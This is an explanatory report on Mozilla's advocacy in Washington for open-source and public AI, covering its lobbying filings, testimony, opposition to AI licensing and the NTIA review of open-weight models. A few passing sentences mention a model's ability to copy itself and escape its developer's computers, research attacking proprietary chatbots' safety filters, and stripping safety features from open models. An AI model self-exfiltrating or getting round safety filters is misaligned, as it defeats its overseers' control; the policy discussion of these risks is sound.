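# Mozilla's advocacy in Washington for open-source and public AI

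## Who speaks for Mozilla in Washington, and how much does it spend?

Mozilla is the American nonprofit group behind Firefox, a free web browser whose code anyone can read and reuse. Since 2023 it has also tried to influence AI policy in Washington. It wants Congress and federal agencies to let developers keep publishing AI models that anyone can download, to reject licensing rules that would favour large companies, and to fund AI as a public good. But it has also asked for binding federal rules, and accepts that some would apply to open-source developers.

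### A charity that owns companies

Mozilla began in 1998 as a community project writing open-source software. In a document that the Justice Department has since published with redactions, Mozilla (2023) described itself as two organisations. The Mozilla Foundation is a charity that backs people and campaigns working for the health of the internet. The Mozilla Corporation, which the Foundation wholly owns, makes Firefox and "advances public policy". Mozilla has since grown to include the makers of the email program Thunderbird, a venture fund, and Mozilla.ai, which builds open-source tools for AI developers. According to Mozilla, the Foundation owns and controls all the companies, and their profits go back to its charitable work.

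Most of Mozilla's money comes from search engines, mainly Google, that pay to be the default in Firefox. Wikipedia's article *Mozilla Corporation* puts the company's 2006 revenue at $66.8 million, 85% of it from Google. The same article gives Google's share as 86% for 2024, though Mozilla doesn't name the payer in its audited accounts.

This has given Mozilla a second cause in Washington, which is in some tension with the first. In May 2025 its chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, testified in the government's antitrust case against Google. He warned that some proposed remedies would hurt small browsers by limiting their choice of default search engine, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Manifesto* (2025). MLex's *Mozilla says US court got it right against Google* (2026) reports that the trial court declined to ban Google's payments, and that Mozilla asked the appeals court in August 2026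 to uphold that decision. Mozilla warned that without the payments it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets", according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Would Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026).

Mozilla warns of a few companies controlling AI, but most of its money comes from one of them, and it has gone to court to keep that money. Readers should know about this financial interest before weighing Mozilla's arguments, though it doesn't show that Google steers Mozilla's AI positions. Some of those positions, like limits on the personal data that companies may collect for training, would presumably hurt Google's business.

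### Weights, open-weight models and open-source AI

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and nobody can run the model without them. When a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and modify it. Such a model is open-weight, even if the developer keeps the training data and code secret. Open-source AI has to meet a stricter standard, and the main reference is a 2024 definition by the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Under the 2024 definition, people must be free to use, study, change and share the system, so the developer has to supply the code and detailed information about the training data along with the weights. Many open-weight models don't meet this definition. The difference matters for Mozilla's case because some of its arguments depend only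 on access to the weights, while others depend on access to the data as well.

### What a lobbying report contains

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires firms and organisations that lobby the federal government to register and then report every quarter. The blogger cainhillier explains in *Feeling the Elephant* that the reports cover who lobbied, on what topics and for how much money. Filers also list the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted, and any senior government jobs their lobbyists have held. The amount is a good-faith estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. Filers name the bills they discussed but don't have to disclose which side they took.

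The Act doesn't count testimony before a committee or a reply to an agency's published request for comments as a lobbying contact. It also excludes open letters and research papers addressed to the public, court briefs, and work in state capitals. An employee who spends less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client isn't legally a lobbyist.

These exceptions cover most of Mozilla's visible work on AI, so its lobbying reports leave out the work described here. Mozilla's *Transparency Report* for the second half of 2024 mentions submissions to the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that reviewed open-weight models that year, and comments on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models. In March 2025 Mozilla answered the Trump administration's request for ideas for an "AI Action Plan". It asked for strong federal legislation and public investment in open-source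 models, according to MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025).

### What Mozilla's filings show

Mozilla's outside lobbyists work for the Washington firm Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2022), which took effect on 9 May 2022, lists the Mozilla Corporation as the client. Tax law limits how much a charity can lobby but not how much a company can, which may be why the Foundation isn't the client. The firm gave the subject as "Issues related to cybersecurity and competition" and didn't mention AI.

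It named four lobbyists, all former officials, with ties to both parties. Lisa Kountoupes had been a White House liaison to the House of Representatives, and MJ Kenny had worked for the Senate Democratic whip. David Peluso had been chief of staff to Republican Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and Adam Hechavarria had been legislative director for Republican Senator Todd Young.

The same four people, along with a fifth, also appear in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Mozilla Corporation*, which covers bills dating back to 2017. One was a large spending bill. The others dealt with how the government handles software flaws it discovers, online sex trafficking, competition between platforms, privacy, and bargaining between platforms and news publishers. None was chiefly about AI. The lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy. So Mozilla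 already had a Washington lobbying operation, built for earlier disputes over the web, when it took up AI.

The only total for the AI years comes from congress.wiki, a database built on disclosure filings. It lists $160,000 that Mozilla reported across four filings, an average of $40,000 a quarter. Because filers round their figures, the true total could be between about $140,000 and $180,000. Mozilla's recent work in the filings covers AI, data privacy and liability for online content.

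The $160,000 figure is unchecked, and the database gives no years for it. A search for the original reports found none for any quarter from the start of 2023 to the autumn of 2026, and it found no registration for lobbyists on Mozilla's own staff. The amounts, issue wording, bills and offices contacted in each of those quarters therefore remain unknown, and multiplying $40,000 by the number of quarters would not give a reliable total for Mozilla's spending since 2023. It is also unclear how much of the money went on AI, because the database splits each filing's amount evenly among the issues listed in it, regardless of how the lobbyists spent their time.

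Google's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, lists seven lobbyists and at least 17 issue areas, from advertising to energy. Under science and technology alone, Google listed open-source software, generative AI and the CREATE AI Act. That bill would make permanent the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers computing power, data and models. Mozilla wants the programme to grow. Google may want that too, but the report doesn't show whether it does.

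Eleven of the largest technology, social media and AI companies and their main trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying between January and June 2026, according to the filings added up in Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). At that rate, they would spend Mozilla's $160,000 in about seventeen hours. Mozilla has four lobbyists. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, 3,570 federal lobbyists, or 26% of the total, worked on AI at least some of the time in 2025, up from 11% in 2020.

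Lobbying fees are a poor guide to Mozilla's wider spending on persuasion. In July 2024 Mozilla told the Senate that the Foundation was putting its entire budget of $30 million a year into philanthropy, advocacy and other programmes on trustworthy AI. The $160,000 in lobbying fees is about 0.5% of that. Mozilla appears to have spent far more on public advocacy than on hired lobbyists, but the comparison is loose because the Corporation is the lobbying client and the Foundation's budget also covers work unrelated to Congress.

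### The people who made the case

Mozilla's own staff made most of its public arguments. Mark Surman, Mozilla's president, sent a statement to one of the Senate's invitation-only AI forums in 2023. Jenn Taylor Hodges and Joel Burke worked on US policy, and Udbhav Tiwari was director of global product policy. Nik Marda worked on AI governance and co-wrote Mozilla's paper on public AI. None of the five is listed as a lobbyist in the 2022 registration or on congress.wiki.

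Tiwari made Mozilla's most prominent appearance before Congress at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on 11 July 2024. The hearing was about privacy, and AI openness took up a small part of the testimony. In *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, Tiwari (2024) asked Congress above all for a binding federal privacy law built on data minimisation, the principle that a company should collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose. Tiwari also said developers should need people's explicit consent before training models on their personal data, and called for more investment in privacy-enhancing technologies such as differential privacy, which blurs a system's outputs so that they are harder to trace back to individuals.

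The link to AI was competition. Training takes enormous amounts of data, so companies gain an advantage from data their rivals lack and have a reason to build what Tiwari called "data moats". He argued that without regulation they would compete by collecting more and more. A privacy law would reduce the reward for doing so and help smaller firms. Mozilla was also working on a broader privacy bill that year. Its *Transparency Report* for the first half of 2024 mentions discussions of APRA, a proposed comprehensive federal privacy law.

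Mozilla presented openness as a way to protect privacy, for two reasons. First, Tiwari argued that outsiders can't hold an AI system to any privacy standard if they can't see what data it collects and how it uses that data. Second, people can run a model on their own device with Mozilla's Llamafile project, so their data never has to reach a company's servers.

The second argument applies to any open-weight model, but the first requires more than published weights. Researchers can use the weights to test how a model behaves, but not to get a list of what went into its training. For the scrutiny Tiwari described, a developer would also have to disclose information about the data, which is much closer to the Open Source Initiative's standard. Tiwari acknowledged "different degrees in the spectrum of openness" but did not say which degree each benefit requires.

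Tiwari's testimony has one sentence on licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. He urged the senators to avoid restrictive licensing that could stifle competition, particularly for small businesses and open-source developers. He then immediately asked for clear privacy rules and a way to enforce them, so quoting only the licensing sentence would badly misrepresent Mozilla's position.

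Marda's contribution was more directly related to the debate over open models. The House set up a bipartisan AI task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. Over most of a year it consulted companies, civil society groups and government officials, and Marda advised it on the benefits and risks of open-source and closed-source models. Whether this advice counted as lobbying depends on details such as whether the task force requested it in writing.

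The task force published its report on 17 December 2024, and Mozilla (2024) welcomed it the same day. Mozilla was most pleased with the findings that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open models and that such models "encourage innovation and competition". The NTIA had reached a similar view of their benefits in July. Mozilla also praised the report's attention to privacy and public AI. But on public AI, the task force recommended only monitoring the NAIRR pilot in preparation for possibly scaling it up, while Mozilla hoped to see it expanded.

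Marda was one of many advisers, and Mozilla's statement shows where Mozilla and the report agreed, but not that Marda changed anyone's mind. The report is therefore not clearly a win for Mozilla. It gave the next Congress findings to work from, but it was not binding.

### The layoffs of 2024

In November 2024, six weeks before that report came out, the Foundation was laying off about 30% of its staff and closing its advocacy and global programmes divisions, according to TechCrunch. A Mozilla spokesperson said the organisation was rethinking how it did advocacy and had no plans to stop.

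The cuts appear to have damaged Mozilla's Washington work less than the headline suggests. They fell on the Foundation, whereas Mozilla said in 2023 that the Corporation was the part that advanced public policy. Mozilla also continued its policy work, with a statement on the House report in December, AI Action Plan comments the following March, and Muhlheim's testimony in May. Its 2025 annual report still listed advocacy among the ways the Foundation supports public-interest technologists. It is harder to establish how many people remained to do this work, because a very small team can produce a steady run of statements.

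## Why did Mozilla oppose AI licensing and limits on open weights?

In 2023 several prominent people asked Congress to require licences for powerful AI models. The best known was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 16 May he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he would create an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. The agency would enforce safety standards and could revoke licences. Altman wanted the standards to focus on dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

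He was mostly worried about future models. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he tells Senator Mazie Hirono that the models of the day didn't need a licensing agency. He wanted one as developers approached artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. Another witness, the psychologist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. A developer would have to show that a model's benefits outweighed its harms, and outside scientists would review the argument. Requiring permission in advance makes most sense when the harm would be too great for a lawsuit to remedy.

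In September 2023 Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal and Republican Senator Josh Hawley published a framework for an AI law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists licensing by an independent oversight body as the first of the framework's five pillars. The senators wanted licensing to cover "sophisticated general purpose AI models", such as GPT-4, and models used in high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, according to DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023). Two campaign groups supported a similar, tiered licensing regime in Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. They thought it could reduce both the harms AI was already causing and the catastrophic ones it might cause later.

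### The open letter of 2023

Mozilla organised an open letter, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, around the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in early November 2023. Its 1,821 signatories include the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and the digital ministers of France and Taiwan. People from Meta, the French AI company Mistral and the venture capital firm a16z also signed, and all three companies had a commercial interest in open models.

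The signatories conceded that people can abuse open models or deploy them badly, but wrote that the same was true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could prevent society-wide harm. They also warned that rushing into the wrong regulation could concentrate power.

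The letter doesn't mention licensing, and its signatories said they disagreed about how developers should manage and release open-source AI. So it is good evidence of their support for openness in general, but not for any particular rule. The signatories also opposed a view that is easy to argue against, that only closed models can be safe. Altman had told the senators that he didn't want to stop the open-source community, which seems inconsistent with that view.

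Surman, Mozilla's president, was more direct in Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI*, which he and a co-author published on 7 November 2023. They criticised the "nods" at the summit towards licensing large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and quoted the Princeton researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that licensing would "increase concentration and may worsen AI risks". In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan had compared licensing to limits on the spread of nuclear weapons and argued that such limits would benefit only the companies already at the top.

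### What Surman told the Senate

The next day Surman spoke at a forum on privacy and liability, one of the AI Insight Forums that Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held that autumn. Surman (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, told the senators that regulation was necessary, and "sooner rather than later", but that it shouldn't build "regulatory moats around the biggest players". He argued that a restrictive licensing regime would disadvantage small firms, start-ups and open-source developers, and turn a few dominant companies into AI's gatekeepers.

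He didn't name Altman, though the statement links to Altman's testimony. He also didn't explain how a licence would have this effect. The most likely explanation is cost. Applying takes lawyers, testing and time, and a large company can spread those costs over far more customers. A volunteer project might not have a legal entity that could apply.

Surman added that small companies and open-source developers should still face oversight and binding rules. He distinguished between effectively banning open-source AI and making every project, open or not, meet "minimum criteria of responsible release". He didn't say what the criteria were or who would check them. If a regulator had to check them before release, they would work much like a licence, so Mozilla's position on this point is less clear than it sounds.

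In favor of openness, he argued that outsiders can find faults more easily when they have access to a system's parts, and that this helps regulators and courts work out who caused a harm. He added that open models also help people test closed ones. Researchers had used open-source AI to develop a method for testing the safety filters of popular proprietary chatbots, and had found a possible way to attack them.

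This example supports both sides. The researchers exposed a weakness that the companies could then try to fix, but they also showed attackers how to exploit it. The NTIA likewise said in its 2024 report that experiments on open weights can reveal new ways to exploit proprietary models, because the two kinds can share properties.

Surman also warned the senators that many companies were using "narratives of openness as a facade" to advance their own interests, and that not everything labeled "open" deserved the label. He wanted regulators to consider who was releasing a model, because a small nonprofit research group can't comply with rules as easily as a large technology company that releases models as part of its business strategy. This limits Mozilla's argument, since it means that publishing weights shouldn't by itself earn a company lighter treatment.

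### Who pays when a chatbot does harm?

Surman used the example of a chatbot to explain how liability should work. A mental health company takes a leading AI lab's model and fine-tunes it, or trains it further for a specific purpose. The chatbot then gives users advice that makes their mental health worse. Should the lab or the company be liable?

Surman's two tests were where the harm came from and who was best placed to prevent it. Some faults, such as prejudice or a tendency to invent facts, are already in the model when the company gets it. The company can reduce them, but the lab can usually do much more. Other risks come from how the company uses the model. For example, it might fine-tune the model on bad advice, or offer it to people in crisis with no way to reach a human. The company would be mainly responsible for those failures.

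He therefore rejected the view that the law should regulate only the companies that deploy AI. He asked for rules that help people discover harm, report it and trace its causes, and that hold those responsible accountable if they don't fix those causes. He admitted that tracing causes would require technical advances. That is a large gap in the proposal, because a court can't divide the blame in the chatbot case if nobody can tell whether the bad advice came from the original training or the fine-tuning.

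It gets harder if the lab has published its weights. The lab may never learn that the mental health company exists, and can't make it install a corrected version. Surman said that open-source developers should act responsibly and reduce risks, but that fear of liability shouldn't paralyse them, especially those doing public-interest and community work. He asked for a "proportionate approach", which is lighter than full liability but isn't an exemption. He didn't say who would compensate an injured user if the responsible developer was a small nonprofit with no money.

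### The Commerce Department's review

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights. The task went to the NTIA, and its request for comments, NTIA (2024), asked about the risks, benefits and implications of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights, and what policy the government should adopt. Such a model is general-purpose, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Examples of these tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and automatically finding and exploiting software flaws.

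Mozilla filed its own comments on 27 March 2024, the day of the deadline. According to its summary in Mozilla (2024), it first set out which parts of an AI system a developer can open and at which stages. It then argued that openness spreads the benefits of AI through competition, advances science, and makes AI safer and more accountable by allowing independent scrutiny. It also warned that bad policy could endanger American leadership in technology.

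Two days earlier Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, had sent Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo a joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it. The organisations ranged from the National Fair Housing Alliance to the R Street Institute, which favours free markets. Kapoor, Narayanan and Schneier signed, as did Joelle Pineau, who gave her affiliation as McGill University here but as Meta in Mozilla's 2023 letter.

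They agreed on three points. The first was that open models can greatly benefit society and that policy should sustain those benefits. As a precedent, they cited an estimate that open-source software is worth more than $8 trillion. They argued that open models cost start-ups and scientists less, and let journalists and regulators check AI systems for discrimination.

They also agreed that the government should act on clear evidence of marginal risk, which is the risk an open model adds beyond closed models and existing tools. In their example, a propagandist can already make disinformation with Photoshop or a closed image generator, so the government should ask how much easier an open model makes it. They thought the amount of computing power used in training was a poor guide to risk and wanted better ways to estimate it.

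The third point was that policy should address well-defined risks with a range of tailored measures. The signatories accepted that openness sometimes makes risks worse, but they thought broad export controls on weights might be impractical and might unconstitutionally restrict scientific discussion. They added in a footnote that the licensing system for export controls could burden small firms most.

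The constitutional argument rests partly on court decisions from around 2000 that treated the source code of encryption software as protected speech, one of which the court later withdrew. The argument is more a reason to draft licensing laws carefully than a barrier to all licensing. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that the First Amendment may give models some protection but doesn't rule out regulation.

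When Mozilla announced the letter, it went further than the signatories had. It listed among the letter's arguments that policy should "focus more on AI applications, not models". Four months earlier, Surman had told the Senate to be sceptical of people who wanted to regulate only applications. The two statements can be reconciled, since Surman was discussing liability and the letter was mainly about restrictions on publishing weights. But they leave some doubt about how much responsibility Mozilla wanted developers to bear.

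Mozilla also wrote that companies with closed systems cited fears of misuse to hide "a clear agenda to stifle competition". It gave no evidence of this motive in the announcement. The safety concern could be right even if some people raising it stood to profit.

### What the NTIA decided

In July 2024, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* recommended no restrictions for the time being. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It recommended that the government collect evidence, if necessary by compelling audits and disclosures, track how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones, and set thresholds for action. It also recommended that the government be ready to restrict access to models if the risks grew.

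NTIA built its analysis on marginal risk, as Mozilla, in its letter, and many others had asked. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, had submitted a very similar definition, and NTIA said commenters generally agreed with the approach.

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. Suppose a new open model writes convincing phishing emails. The risk must be greater than if the developer had kept the weights private. It must also exceed the risk from smaller AI models and from tools that don't use AI. Finally, it must exceed the risk from existing open models, because restricting a new model achieves little if criminals already have an equally good one.

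This test protects open models from blame for problems that would exist anyway. But its baseline rises with every release. Once a developer has published a dangerous model, the next equally dangerous one adds little marginal risk. NTIA recognized part of this problem and warned that the existence of unsafe systems didn't make it wise to distribute another. It also admitted that most research covers models already on the internet, so the evidence for a restriction might arrive only after the release it should have stopped. That delay matters more for open weights because developers can't recall them.

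The agency was also more concerned about misuse than Mozilla. *A Third Way on AI*, which Surman co-wrote, had called proprietary technologies "just as likely to be abused". NTIA found that people can strip the safety features from an open model more easily than they can get around those of a closed one, and that some of the defences available to closed models don't work reliably on open ones. It declined to recommend restrictions mainly because it couldn't tell how much extra harm open models would cause. For example, it judged that no model available in mid-2024, open or closed, helped people make weapons of mass destruction more than the internet already did.

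NTIA agreed with only part of Mozilla's case on competition. It thought open weights would help businesses that build products on top of AI models, because they wouldn't have to train a model themselves or depend on a supplier that could cut them off. But it thought open weights were unlikely to change competition much among the companies making the most advanced models, since a challenger would still need enormous computing power. It also saw a risk that open weights would make the market look more competitive than it was, a concern close to Surman's warning about openness as a facade.

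Jenn Taylor Hodges gave Mozilla's reaction in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (1 August 2024). Mozilla welcomed NTIA's decision not to restrict open models and its use of marginal risk. It accepted that open weights alone wouldn't bring lasting competition, and quoted NTIA's finding that the evidence didn't rule out future restrictions. It also asked the government to fund open-source AI and to involve the agencies responsible for civil rights, competition and science in future decisions.

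Mozilla wrote that it appreciated that NTIA had "heard these concerns". The outcome matched much of what Mozilla had asked for, but NTIA received 332 comments, and far richer organisations had made similar points. Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* includes comments from Google, Meta, IBM and a16z praising open models. The initiative had signed Mozilla's letter and chose which responses to highlight, so its list isn't a fair sample. Even so, these comments make it very hard to credit Mozilla with the result. They also complicate the story of large companies trying to shut open models out, since several of the largest defended them.

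### Would a size threshold answer Mozilla's objection?

Mozilla's competition argument is strongest against broad licensing. Under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, a start-up selling facial recognition could need a licence even if its model was small. The cost would burden the start-up but be trivial for Google.

The argument is much weaker against the licensing Altman described. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law shouldn't slow down small companies, researchers or open-source models working at a smaller scale, according to Tech Policy Press. Only models above a threshold would need a licence. The easiest threshold would be the computing power used in training, but Altman preferred one based on what a model can do, such as helping to create new biological agents. GeekWire (2023) reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models. Licensing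 only those companies would burden the dominant firms but few of their small rivals.

A threshold would still leave some competition problems. A start-up would need a licence just as it grew large enough to challenge OpenAI. A fixed threshold would also cover more and more developers as training gets cheaper and small models improve, unless the agency kept raising it. Altman said the computing threshold would have to change over time. That would give the agency a great deal of discretion and give large companies a reason to lobby.

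The most serious problem is that many small developers download and adapt a large model trained by a company such as Meta instead of training their own. A threshold would spare them from applying for a licence, but it wouldn't help them if Meta's licence stopped it from publishing its weights. Mozilla's argument is convincing here, but the damage comes from a ban on open release, not from licensing itself. An agency could license the training of large models and still let developers publish the weights of those that passed its tests. For models that failed, the decision would depend on whether the marginal risk of release outweighed the benefits, and competition is only one of the considerations.

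The competition argument shows that licensing harms competition, and that the amount of harm depends heavily on where the threshold is and what the licence forbids. It doesn't rule out every licensing scheme, and someone who expects AI to help terrorists build biological weapons could accept it fully and still want licences.

A threshold can't easily meet other objections to licensing. In a paper on approving AI models the way the FDA approves drugs, Carpenter (2024) argues that the product is difficult to define and the harms are deeply uncertain. Kapoor and Narayanan thought licensing wasn't feasible. But that objection partly undercuts the worry about gatekeepers, because an unenforceable rule would keep out only the competitors that obey it anyway. Brookings, a Washington think tank, published the criticism that licensing only the largest models wouldn't go far enough. Extending licences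 to smaller models would answer that criticism but strengthen Mozilla's.

Mozilla never said which threshold, if any, would satisfy it. Surman and Tiwari both objected to "restrictive" licensing, which leaves room for a narrower kind, while *A Third Way on AI* dismissed the licensing of large language models without mentioning size. The best evidence is Mozilla's position on SB 1047, a California safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. In August 2024, Mozilla still urged the governor to veto it, according to a forum post, *[August 2024] Mozilla encourages Gavin Newsom to veto popular AI regulation bill*. The comparison is imperfect because the bill dealt with developers' responsibility for harm rather than licences, but its high threshold did not win Mozilla's support.

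The same post lists Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI among the bill's opponents. By May 2025 Altman had also stopped asking for licences, which OpenAI may once have seen as a way to keep rivals out. Fortune (2025) reported that he was instead asking the Senate for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

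## What is public AI, and what has Mozilla asked the government to fund?

On 30 September 2024, Mozilla published a paper titled *Public AI: Making AI Work for Everyone, by Everyone*. In it, Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman called for a non-commercial alternative to the AI industry, which governments, charities and companies would build together, partly with public money.

### Why the market leaves gaps

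Some uses of AI would be worth a lot to society but wouldn't make much money, so companies have little reason to build them. Mozilla's *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024), the post announcing the paper, gives three examples: detecting illegal mines, helping citizens deliberate over policy, and matching cancer patients to clinical trials. People living near an illegal mine would benefit from a tool that finds it, but they probably can't pay for one, and a company can't easily charge everyone else who benefits. Marda said in the Economic Security Project's *New Research Offers Blueprint to Build Public AI* (2024) that such projects "aren't being pursued at scale because they can't generate a profit".

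This is the usual economic argument for public funding, and it works well for the illegal mining example. It is weaker for clinical trials, because drug companies need patients and so have a reason to pay for matching. The argument shows that the market will neglect some useful projects, but it doesn't establish which ones a government should fund or how much it should spend.

Mozilla's other argument, about power, was that society can't rely on a few companies to build everything it needs from AI. It compared public AI with buses, national postal services and public broadcasting, which give people a choice and put pressure on private competitors. It also mentioned the choice between commercial browsers and "nonprofit-backed" ones, such as its own.

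The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good* summarises the three-part definition of public AI. "Public goods" are open resources at every level of development, from computing power and data to models and tools. "Public orientation" means focusing on the needs of people and communities, especially those the market overlooks. "Public use" means prioritising applications that serve the public interest. The definition doesn't depend on who owns a project, and Marda, Sun and Surman didn't want to replace private companies.

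The paper proposes that companies release models and tools as open source, nonprofits support applications and provide philanthropic money, and governments fund open infrastructure and favour public AI when they buy software. According to Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI*, the paper also recommends antitrust action, financial incentives for public AI and protections for workers. Mozilla promised to expand Common Voice, its collection of voice recordings in many languages, which developers can use to train models.

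### From public data to a working tool

Six weeks later Mozilla (2024) applied these ideas to FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology), an initiative the Energy Department was planning and had asked for advice on. Mozilla wanted the department to make its work "public by default". One of Mozilla's examples was a small academic institution with a promising idea and a dataset nobody else has, but no AI specialists.

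Suppose the institution studies battery materials. The department would publish unclassified data from its laboratories, and the institution could combine the materials data with its own. The institution could apply for time on the department's supercomputers, and Mozilla wanted officials to work with outside groups so that more small teams would know they could apply. Instead of training a model from scratch, the institution could adapt one the department had already built and released. Mozilla wanted the model's licence to meet at least the Open Source Initiative's definition, and ideally wanted the training data released as well. The department and a civil society group would help the institution adapt the model, perhaps into a tool that predicts which materials are worth testing.

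The help at the end may matter most, since free model weights are of little use to people who don't know how to adapt them. Mozilla didn't explain who would maintain the tool after the collaboration ended. Mozilla also had an interest in the answer to the department's questions, because it suggested working with "ecosystem connectors like Mozilla".

The filing uses "public investment" where the September paper uses "public goods". The terms aren't equivalent, because volunteers can create a public good without any government money. Mozilla may just have been adapting its language for a department with a budget.

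### Who should own it?

Public AI Network (2024), a white paper from a group that had developed its own definition of "public AI" in public discussions, credits the term to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders. The group's definition is stricter than Mozilla's. It requires that everyone have access, free or at cost, that the public have ultimate control, and that someone permanently fund and maintain the results. The last requirement addresses the problem of the abandoned battery tool.

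The difference matters when a company publishes one model's weights and then keeps the next model closed. Mozilla could still consider the first release a useful contribution to public AI. The release would fail the network's test, because the public doesn't control the model and can't count on anyone to maintain it. *Public AI* (2025), from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, likewise treats public control, though not necessarily state ownership, as the minimum condition, on the grounds that people can use open-source AI for purely private ends.

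*The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), by Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, proposed a much larger role for the government. It called for data centres, cloud services and models that the government would fund, own and run with its own staff, alongside private industry. Sitaraman directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy centre, and Pascal is a former White House official.

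They also wanted to regulate AI companies like utilities. Their precedent was the rule that barred railways from owning companies whose goods they carried, such as coal producers. A railway that owned a coal company could overcharge rival producers or refuse to carry their coal. A similar rule for AI could stop a company that rents out computing power from developing models that compete with its customers'.

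Openness is central to Mozilla's plan but not to Vanderbilt's. Sitaraman and Pascal set aside the debate over open and closed models. They also argued that if AI became dangerous enough to threaten humanity, it would be better for government staff to encounter it first, in a closed and classified facility. A government could follow their whole plan without publishing any model weights.

The two groups still worked together. On 2 October 2024 Mozilla, the Vanderbilt centre and the Economic Security Project, a nonprofit, held a workshop in Washington to prepare an agenda for the next administration. About 30 people took part, according to the Economic Security Project's *Designing a Public AI Workshop* (2024). They discussed how to buy chips, which kinds of infrastructure were most valuable, and how to avoid subsidising what companies would do anyway. The organisers listed these questions but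 didn't report any answers.

Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke in support of public AI. Marda had been chief of staff of that office's technology division until late 2023. So Mozilla had good access to the Biden White House, but the election a month later made that access much less useful. Sitaraman and Parek (2025) trace their paper, *The Global Rise of Public AI*, to the workshop and compare government programmes in nine countries, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence*.

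### What Mozilla asked the Trump administration for

In February 2025 the new administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. Mozilla replied in March, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July.

Mozilla asked the government to encourage open-source AI, use it in its own work and avoid restricting it through export controls. It argued that this would save taxpayers money, prevent dependence on a single supplier and lead more of the world to build on American technology. As evidence on cost, it cited a McKinsey report in which 60% of decision-makers said open-source AI was cheaper to implement than proprietary tools. Mozilla worked with McKinsey on that report, and the figure doesn't cover the cost of running and maintaining a system.

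Mozilla got much of this. The White House encouraged open-source and open-weight models, left developers to decide whether to release their weights, and planned to promote open models to small businesses. But it didn't tell federal agencies to prefer open models, and such a preference would probably have helped open-source developers more than general encouragement.

**Shared computing and data.** Mozilla asked the government to support NAIRR, its resource for AI researchers, and in its policy priorities for 2025 and 2026 asked it to fund both NAIRR and FASST. The White House's action plan included continuing the NAIRR pilot with technology companies, preparing a "lean and sustainable" way of running it, and building more scientific datasets. But only Congress could appropriate money for the full programme, which a federal task force had estimated in 2023 would cost $2.6 billion over six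 years.

House sponsors reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, the bill to make NAIRR permanent, in March 2025, but Congress hadn't passed it by the end of the year. NAIRR was then still a pilot under the National Science Foundation, which had begun looking for an organisation to run a longer-lasting version; its status after 2025 is unclear. Mozilla's support for NAIRR is well documented, but its summary of the March submission and its announcement of the policy priorities don't mention the bill, so they aren't evidence that Mozilla endorsed it.

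Mozilla wanted policies to prevent monopolies in AI, and its priorities include a new antitrust law against companies that unfairly favour their own products. The White House proposed making it easier for start-ups and academics to buy computing power. But it also did nearly the opposite of what Mozilla wanted by ordering a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years, to make sure they didn't hold back AI.

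**Accountability.** MLex reported that Mozilla told the White House "well-designed regulation is needed to make AI more trustworthy". Mozilla's public summary of the submission is vaguer, referring to "effective governance". Mozilla also urged officials there to target particular harms rather than restrict AI models overall.

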